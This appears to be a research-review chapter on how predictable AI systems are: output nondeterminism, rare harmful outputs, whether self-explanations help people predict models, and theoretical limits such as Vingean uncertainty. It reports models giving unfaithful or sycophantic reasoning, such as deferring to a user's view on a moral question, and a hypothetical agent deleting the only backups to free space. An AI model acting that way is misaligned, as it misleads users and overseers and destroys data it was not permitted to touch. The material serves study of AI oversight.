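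An advantage of the ratings is that people can read them. If an assessor expects a model to fail because a question demands more logical reasoning than the model has handled before, a user can understand the warning and perhaps simplify the question. But the forecast comes from the model's past results and would be the same whatever the model computed internally, so it doesn't provide feature traceability.

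### Why the same question can get different answers

An assessor can't forecast a single run perfectly if the model's answer varies from one run to the next. Much of this variation is deliberate, since language models usually draw each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical questions should get identical answers, but in practice they often don't.

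The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

This doesn't explain why the order would change between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the usual software for running language models gives identical results when it processes an identical set of requests. The software avoids the commonly suggested cause, which is that graphics processors work on many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish.

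To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different word.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

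The company then rewrote the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds with the standard software to 42 seconds.

The variation looks aleatory to a user, who can't know what other people are asking, but it is epistemic to an engineer with a full record of the server's load. Removing the variation would help an investigator reproduce a disputed output exactly. It would help much less with prediction, because a model can be hard to predict even without randomness.

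### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time poses a different problem from one that is wrong now and then. Statisticians separate the two by dividing error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose a coding model attempts the same task many times, and its program passes a test in 70 percent of runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.7. This is 0.3 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and the total error is $0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30$.

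The variance also limits how accurate predictions can be. Even an assessor given the exact 70 percent pass rate could do no better than forecast 0.7 each time, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Better assessors can learn to predict consistent errors, but they can only estimate how often inconsistent ones will occur.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division to study how language models fail. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when a model's errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely inconsistent. In the coding example, it is 0.7. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question.

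The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. To check whether this was simply because harder questions need more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still substantially more inconsistent, although its accuracy was about the same. Splitting the coding agents' runs by number of actions showed a similar pattern.

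This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model might run longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a useful warning sign, but cutting the model's reasoning short would not necessarily help.

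The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy. A model can have higher incoherence and still fail less often. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that fails once in a hundred runs scores 0.99, while one that passes 70 percent of the time scores 0.70. The first model's failures are more inconsistent, but it has far fewer of them.

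One remedy is to run the model several times and average the results. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias didn't change. Averaging works for exam questions, but not when an agent takes actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from tasks with known right answers, where they believe training rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

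### Agents' actions and rare failures

Most of these measures concern whether a model will get a test question right. Someone who deploys an agent (a system that takes actions to carry out tasks) also needs to know what it will do along the way. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. An assessor might correctly forecast a 95 percent chance of success, but the agent could succeed by compressing old logs or by deleting the only backups. Hägele and colleagues studied coding agents, but they compared which tests the finished code passed, not which actions the agents chose.

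The formal definition could cover actions, since "valid" can mean that the agent deletes nothing without permission. An assessor would then need examples of agents breaking this rule, and there may be very few examples of the most serious failures. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate how often rare failures happen, without predicting exactly when.

Ordinary tests easily miss rare failures. If a model responds harmfully to a request once in 10,000 runs, a hundred runs have a 99 percent chance of producing no harmful responses. But a service that receives a million such requests a day would average about a hundred harmful responses daily.

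Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

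Running every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate these probabilities from 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in use, but estimates for many requests together helped predict the average and worst-case risk on new requests.

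*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how risk grows as a model handles more queries. It measures the probabilities of bad behaviour on a set of test queries and extrapolates to a much larger number of queries. The forecasts assume that later queries will be of the same kind as the test queries, which is doubtful if people start using the model for something new.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often prompts lead to extreme behaviour, such as a very long answer that wastes computing power. The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce answers of more than 2,000 words. The researchers generate more prompts like those and find that a tenth of them produce more than 5,000 words. They repeat the process, and 30 percent of the new group produce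 more than 8,000. The overall probability of an answer of more than 8,000 words is then $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 0.3 percent.

The method needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, and needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. But a formula assembles the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers took the vocabulary from a different model. They warn that the results can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often a failure will happen in real use.

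OpenAI's deployment simulation, as Eshra and colleagues describe it, measures behaviour in conversations that resemble real use, but it can't give precise estimates for very rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests continuing the measurement after release by tracking the highest probability of bad behaviour found among users' queries. A developer could then update its forecast of how much longer the model can run at low risk.

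## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant the main reason was a short employment history. The applicant might reasonably expect the model to approve an otherwise identical application after two more years in the job. If it still refuses, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, even if it described the original refusal correctly. People who ask for traceability often assume that predictability comes with it. Researchers test this assumption by giving people or models an explanation and checking whether they get better at predicting what the system will do.

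### Measuring the value of an explanation

Simulatability is how well a person or another model can predict a system's output on a new input. The usual experiment has two rounds. In the first, the simulator (whoever is making the predictions) sees an input, the system's answer and a changed version of the input, and predicts the answer to the changed version. In the second, the simulator also sees an explanation of the original answer. The researchers then run the system on the changed input to find out which predictions were right. The explanation's value is the gain in accuracy:

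$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

A simulator's task is harder than an assessor's because a simulator has to predict the system's answer, not only whether it will be correct.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

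If simulators are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the gain is 6 points and the normalised gain is 30 percent. The normalised figure helps compare easy and hard tasks, but it can make a small improvement sound large.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Most of these experiments use self-explanations, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Those reasons may not reflect what produced the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. Step-by-step reasoning written beforehand can affect the answer, but it may leave out something that mattered.

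In an example from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked the open model Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Someone who had read the reasoning would not have expected the order of the list to matter.

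*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists other ways models produce coherent but misleading reasons, including sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). It adds that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs, so researchers can't tell from a single run whether its explanations are faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people can't trust self-explanations in general. But an unfaithful explanation might still help someone predict what the model will do, so researchers have to test for that separately.

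### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as simulators. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed them in seven ways. Some changes were small edits, such as replacing "all" with "some". Others were new questions that a language model wrote.

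In the human study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Yet their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the changed question. They helped less when the change affected a condition the explanation didn't discuss, and some were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

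Language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation. A weaker simulator improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. Part of this gain may reflect the models guessing more often, because they could decline to predict. The models were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is a reason for caution about the other studies of self-explanations, most of which used only models as simulators.

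### The strongest positive evidence

Mayne and colleagues found clearer benefits. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The changed input was usually another real record that differed in one or two features, which avoids the unrealistic combinations that artificial edits can produce. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, self-explanations improved the accuracy of five simulators by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was 11 to 37 percent. By subject, this gain ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

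Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues ran two open models repeatedly to estimate the highest normalised gain possible given this randomness. The estimated limits were 78 and 91 percent, but the actual gains were both about 35 percent.

The averages also include some very bad explanations. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

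An explanation can help someone predict a model even if it doesn't describe the model's own computation. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations improved prediction more in all five model families, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. Across the families, explanations from other models provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible argument for the answer, which another capable model could write without access to the first model's workings.

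### Attributions in words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared self-explanations with input attributions. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers got the attributions by altering parts of the passage. They then presented the results in a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence.

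| Explanation given to the simulator | Average gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.6 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model to read more fluently | 2.1 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 |

The 13.8-point gain is good evidence that an input trace can help people predict what a system will do, at least when the task is to find an answer in a passage. But the form of the trace matters a great deal. Single words lack context, and attributions rewritten to be more fluent were less useful than a fixed template that quoted the influential sentence.

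Step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by giving the simulator part of the reasoning it needed to work out the answer. Two questions about one passage can overlap, so reasoning about the first may give away the answer to the second. In one case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. From this, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. Reasoning by Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

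### Training models to explain themselves

If models leave out what influenced their answers, developers could train them to include it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this by rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answers. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and have the model answer with and without it. The simulator reads the model's reasoning on the question with the cue and predicts its answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely, and the process repeats for up to six rounds. The method rewards reasoning that mentions the professor's influence on the answer,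 but it doesn't stop the model from deferring to professors.

In one test, a user asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and reasoned that the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

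Training with cues added about 35 points to a score that combines detecting a cue's influence with avoiding false alarms. On one dataset, the share of answers changed by a cue that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent after training. The results were much weaker when the changed question was simply a related one, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. In that case, accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

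The training didn't produce a general tendency to disclose either. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and ordinary changes. For cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the method raised the score only from 53 to 57 percent.

### Unusual behaviour

When researchers plant a cue, they know in advance what might have influenced the model. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour whose causes they didn't know. They had AI agents search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs.

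These experiments provided the test questions. A simulator read the original exchange and predicted whether a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. The five simulators ranged from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Self-explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the simulators' predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models to give the explanations that the agents had found. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The models had learned to state confidently which specific edits would change their behaviour, but they were often wrong. The stronger simulators had already been predicting fairly well from the exchange alone, so wrong explanations were more likely to lower their accuracy.

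Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They then did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same exchange. But in another test, with Qwen3-8B and a Llama model, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. This suggests that the models were learning patterns in behaviour, with no special access to their own workings. Mayne and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for self-explanations, which suggests some special access, so it remains unclear whether models have it.

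Tools that read internal features didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues let Opus 4.8 query a sparse autoencoder and two other tools that describe a model's activations in words. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was 0.814 with the exchange alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools. The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. One of them explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered.

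This is evidence against relying on lists of active features, but it is weaker evidence about circuit tracing, which Karvonen and colleagues didn't test. They ruled out interventions because changing the model or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment the simulator was meant to predict.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. A medical record has a short list of named features, and a simple rule about age and chest pain may cover most changes to the record. The August study looked for surprising behaviour, where a merely plausible explanation is most likely to be wrong.

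How much an explanation helps also depends on the strength of the simulator. A weak simulator can benefit from any sensible discussion of a question, including facts it lacks, while a strong one already has those facts and needs information about the particular model. This would explain why the weaker simulator gained twice as much in Hong and Roth's January study, and why explanations from unrelated models worked almost as well as self-explanations.

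Whether an explanation helps can also depend on which inputs are changed. If the bank's explanation mentions employment, it will help someone predict the effect of a longer employment history but not of a new address, and it may even lead them to think the address doesn't matter. The impossibility theorems show that attributions such as SHAP can have the same weakness. In the January study, people gained 6 points when the researchers changed a question by adding background facts, but lost 2 points on new questions written by GPT-3.5.

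These studies differ in task, simulator and changed inputs at once, so comparing them can't show which matters most. Anyone who claims that an explanation makes a system more predictable should therefore specify who was predicting and how the inputs had changed.

### Feeling able to predict

The gap between confidence and accuracy in the January study also appears with much simpler systems. Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the average is the score. The statements cover whether:

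- the system behaves predictably
- the user can tell which responses are likely
- the user has seen enough responses to predict its behaviour
- past responses show what to expect
- the behaviour follows a consistent pattern
- the user can tell the reasons for its decisions

To validate the scale, Schuff and colleagues tested it on 200 people, each of whom saw one of five versions of their fictional shape classifier. The scores differed between versions when one was clearly more predictable than the other, but not always when they were similarly predictable.

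Another 200 people studied a working system that classifies short restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Like a credit scorecard, it allows perfectly faithful explanations. Participants saw 20 reviews with the system's decisions, predicted its decisions on new reviews, and filled in the questionnaire. Some saw no explanations, some saw a heatmap highlighting the important words, and others saw the same information as a bar chart. Two more groups of 25 saw no explanations and used versions with random noise added to the word scores.

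People rated the system as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the explanations had no detectable effect on how well they predicted its decisions. Noise made people's predictions less accurate without making the system feel less predictable. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between the questionnaire score and the number of correct predictions was only 0.05. In a more flexible analysis that accounted for other factors, the two were modestly linked, and people who trusted the system more predicted its decisions less accurately.

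The groups were small, so the study may have missed modest effects, and it can't show whether heatmaps raised the ratings or bar charts lowered them. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked the noise because they had their own opinion of whether each review was positive, which made the system seem familiar. The coloured shapes gave them nothing similar to rely on. If this is right, the illusion may be strongest with systems that do familiar tasks in ordinary language.

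### Checking whether users can predict a system

If a regulator required a system to be predictable and checked by asking users whether they found it so, a provider might raise its score by replacing a bar chart with a heatmap, and making the system more random might not lower the score. Explanations could also raise the score directly, because one of the six statements is about whether users can tell the reasons for decisions. Users would agree with that statement more strongly after reading a convincing explanation, even if it was false.

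It would be better for the bank to test whether borrowers can predict the model's decisions. The bank could show borrowers a set of past decisions, include explanations for half of the borrowers, and ask everyone to predict the decisions on new applications. Some of the new applications should differ in features that the explanations don't mention. The bank should also report how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still mislead some borrowers, who might spend two years fixing the wrong thing.

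A questionnaire would still be useful alongside this test, because accuracy figures alone wouldn't show whether users are overconfident. Users who rate a system as highly predictable but predict it badly may rely on it when they shouldn't.

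## Are there limits in principle to predicting a capable system?

If borrowers predict a bank's model badly, the bank can try explaining it more clearly or using a simpler one. Some theorists argue that these improvements would never be enough for a sufficiently capable system. One version of the argument starts from chess and concludes that an observer can't work out what a more capable system will do. Researchers at Google DeepMind have identified a different obstacle, which is that even a brilliant observer may not have enough information.

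### The chess argument

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted, unaided, every move it would make. If one of them could, that programmer could have beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by playing the same moves, and none of them could play at that level. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, the programmers had to give up the ability to predict the machine's moves in order to build one that played better than they did.

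They could still predict that it would try to win, because they had designed it to search for moves leading to winning positions. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, shows that this confidence doesn't come from predicting the moves. In its example, a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and another program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the player will suspect that it found something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

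Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. The general rule the article states applies only where perfect play is impossible. This excludes noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligent opponent couldn't outplay an adult who knows the best moves. The rule also covers only prediction without a machine's help.

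### When predicting the outcome is enough

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport and is able to.

Predicting whether a system will succeed requires knowing its ability as well as its goal. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports playing ten games against the chess program Stockfish, which started each one without its queen. Stockfish's goal was still to win, but it lost nine of the ten games.

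Predicting the outcome is enough for safety only if the predicted outcome covers everything that could go wrong. In chess it does, because no sequence of legal moves hurts anyone. But a driver could reach the airport on time, as predicted, by speeding along the pavement, and a company's agent could free up server space by deleting the only backups.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would therefore include side effects in the goal by requiring that the consequences of the system's actions don't harm humans. Someone then has to verify what the system is trying to do, since nobody can check its behaviour in every situation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the system's designer to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. They admit this position is awkward, but doubt that any other guarantee is possible for a system that has to solve unforeseen problems.

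### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the chess argument to any system smarter than humans. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

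The proof fails because making the same decisions as a system doesn't require being as smart as it is. A child who copies moves from a phone running Stockfish can beat a grandmaster without being any good at chess. Similarly, developers can often predict a program's output by running a copy of it. One reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could even do Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though this would take impossibly long because a person lacks the computing power. Running a copy also requires the exact input, which may be unavailable for an agent whose next input depends on how the world responds to its last action.

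Even a sound proof would show only that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. People might still predict many of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human players' moves with those of the chess engine Leela. One strong version of Leela chose the same move as the human about 40 percent of the time, whether the human was a weak amateur or a fairly good one. An amateur who expected Leela to play the move they would have played themselves would therefore often have been right.

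Yampolskiy also appeals to two results about computer programs in general. According to Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. Under Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, we can find out what some complex programs will do only by running them. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes are predictable at a coarser level of description.

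It is still true that in a complex domain, an observer who is less capable than a system, and can't run it or anything comparable, can't reliably predict everything it will do. This limits what borrowers and many regulators can predict. But it doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, because a system can be safe without anyone knowing exactly what it will do.

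### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a limit that would apply even to an observer far more capable than the AI system. The observer has watched the AI make decisions in one setting and seen the results, and wants to predict its decisions in another. The AI acts as if it had a world model, a set of equations for how each thing depends on others and on hidden factors. It chooses the decision that is best according to that model. Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the AI works inside.

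The main assumptions favour the observer, who knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has as much data as needed. The AI is also "grounded", meaning its world model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original setting. Even so, more than one world model can meet these conditions.

In their example, shown in the table below, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the differences between them are hidden. Types 1 and 4 already have their blood pressure under control. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that controls blood pressure in everyone.

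| Patient type | Recovers in original setting | With second drug, world model 1 | With second drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (controlled) | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 (controlled) | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recovery rate | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both world models match everything the observer has seen. They also make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the second drug doesn't change. Their predictions differ for the other three types, because nobody has seen what happens when a drug controls those patients' blood pressure. An AI with world model 1 will choose B for the new patients, and an AI with world model 2 will choose A.

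### Weak and strong predictability

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever valid world model the AI has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. If there were a third and the observer could rule out only that one, the AI would be only weakly predictable, but that might be enough for a hospital if the third treatment is the dangerous one.

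The observer can set bounds on each treatment's recovery rate by considering the best and worst cases. In the original setting, 40 percent of patients had controlled blood pressure. All of them recovered with B and half of them with A. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60 percent might recover under the new conditions, so the recovery rate is between 40 and 100 percent with B and between 20 and 80 percent with A. Since these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

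More generally, let $p$ be the share of patients who already had controlled blood pressure, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be their recovery rates with each treatment. The observer can rule out A if the worst case for B is better than the best case for A:

$$p\,r_B > p\,r_A + (1 - p).$$

At the recovery rates in the example, this requires $p$ to be more than two-thirds. The AI is easier to predict the more the original setting resembles the new one. Bellot and colleagues prove that when neither treatment passes this test against the other, there are always valid world models that favour different decisions, so better analysis of the same data wouldn't help unless the observer made further assumptions.

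If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of behavioural data can rule out any decision. Watching the AI in several settings can narrow the bounds, but they widen if the AI pursues something slightly different from recovery. In the example, B could be at most 40 percentage points worse than A, but the calculated limit rises to 64 points if the AI's own measure of success counts only 90 percent of recoveries. If the observer knows nothing about how that measure relates to recovery, there is no useful limit. This also matters for the chess argument, because Deep Blue's programmers could predict its aim only because they had chosen it.

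The bounds are pessimistic because they allow for every world model that fits the data. In the example, hidden differences between patients can affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. If blood pressure had been unrelated to those differences, the patients with controlled blood pressure would have been typical of all patients. The observer could then have predicted that 100 percent of patients would recover with B and 50 percent with A, and that the AI would therefore choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind tightens the bounds.

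### Asking the system to choose

An observer who can give an AI new problems can learn much more than one who only watches it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about an agent that has a known goal and keeps making perfect choices while someone changes how its environment works. In that ideal case, the agent's choices reveal its causal model of everything that affects the goal.

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, try to recover one part of a world model at a time. Suppose an agent can attempt a step ten times, and the observer offers it a choice between two targets, such as exactly six successes or exactly seven. An agent that acts on a success rate of 70 percent should prefer seven to both six and eight. The observer raises the targets until the agent switches from preferring the higher one to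 preferring the lower one, then estimates the rate from the switching point.

With ten attempts and an agent that chooses perfectly, the estimate is within 4.5 percentage points of the true rate. If the agent can fall up to 10 percent short of the best possible performance, the margin of error for a true rate of 70 percent grows to about 8 points. The guarantee covers only the parts of the environment where the agent performs this well. Lu and colleagues prove that elsewhere, a world model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour won't match the real environment.

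### What internal evidence can add

Internal evidence might show which of the two world models the medical AI has. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on 270 small networks that judged strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, so a network could learn either rule. All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in training. But on strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few judged by the first bracket alone.

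Li and colleagues looked for attention patterns that tracked nesting errors in the familiar strings. Networks with these patterns were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, so internal evidence helped distinguish networks that had behaved almost identically.

The patterns didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. Ablating attention made networks with one type of pattern worse at applying the nesting rule, but networks with another type better at it. A feature can therefore help predict behaviour even if it works against that behaviour. But researchers need many comparable networks to discover such a link, and a company with one large model doesn't have them.

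In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues worked mainly with one model, Llama 3 8B. They copied the internal features that encode a key step from the model's run on a new prompt into its run on a familiar one. If the answer to the familiar prompt changed as it should, the model had probably done that step correctly on the new prompt. This test was the best predictor of correct answers in 8 of 10 unfamiliar settings. When they changed the currency format in questions about prices, the test's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence.

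The method has to run the model on the new prompt, so it can warn that an answer may be wrong but can't forecast behaviour before the prompt is known. Researchers also need to know which step to look for. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where they knew little about the mechanism, the method's advantage over confidence-based prediction was much smaller.

Evidence from inside a system can supply missing information, but predicting the system's behavior still takes computation. Deep Blue's programmers had its complete code and still couldn't predict its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that someone inspecting a system's design might be able to verify that it is searching for ethical solutions without learning which one it will find.

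### Setting bounds instead of forecasting

Many useful requirements can be met without an exact forecast. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Li and colleagues compare such limits to the tolerances of engineering instruments, which specify where an instrument may fail. Weak predictability is also such a bound. For example, a company doesn't need to know which files an agent will delete if it can rule out the agent deleting the backups.

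One way to justify a bound is to infer it from the system's goal and world model, but the limits on behavioural evidence apply to that inference. Another is to restrict what the system can do. Titotal could beat Stockfish without foreseeing its moves because removing its queen was enough. Likewise, the company could give its agent an account that can't delete backups. As long as that restriction holds, the bound doesn't depend on predicting the agent's plans.

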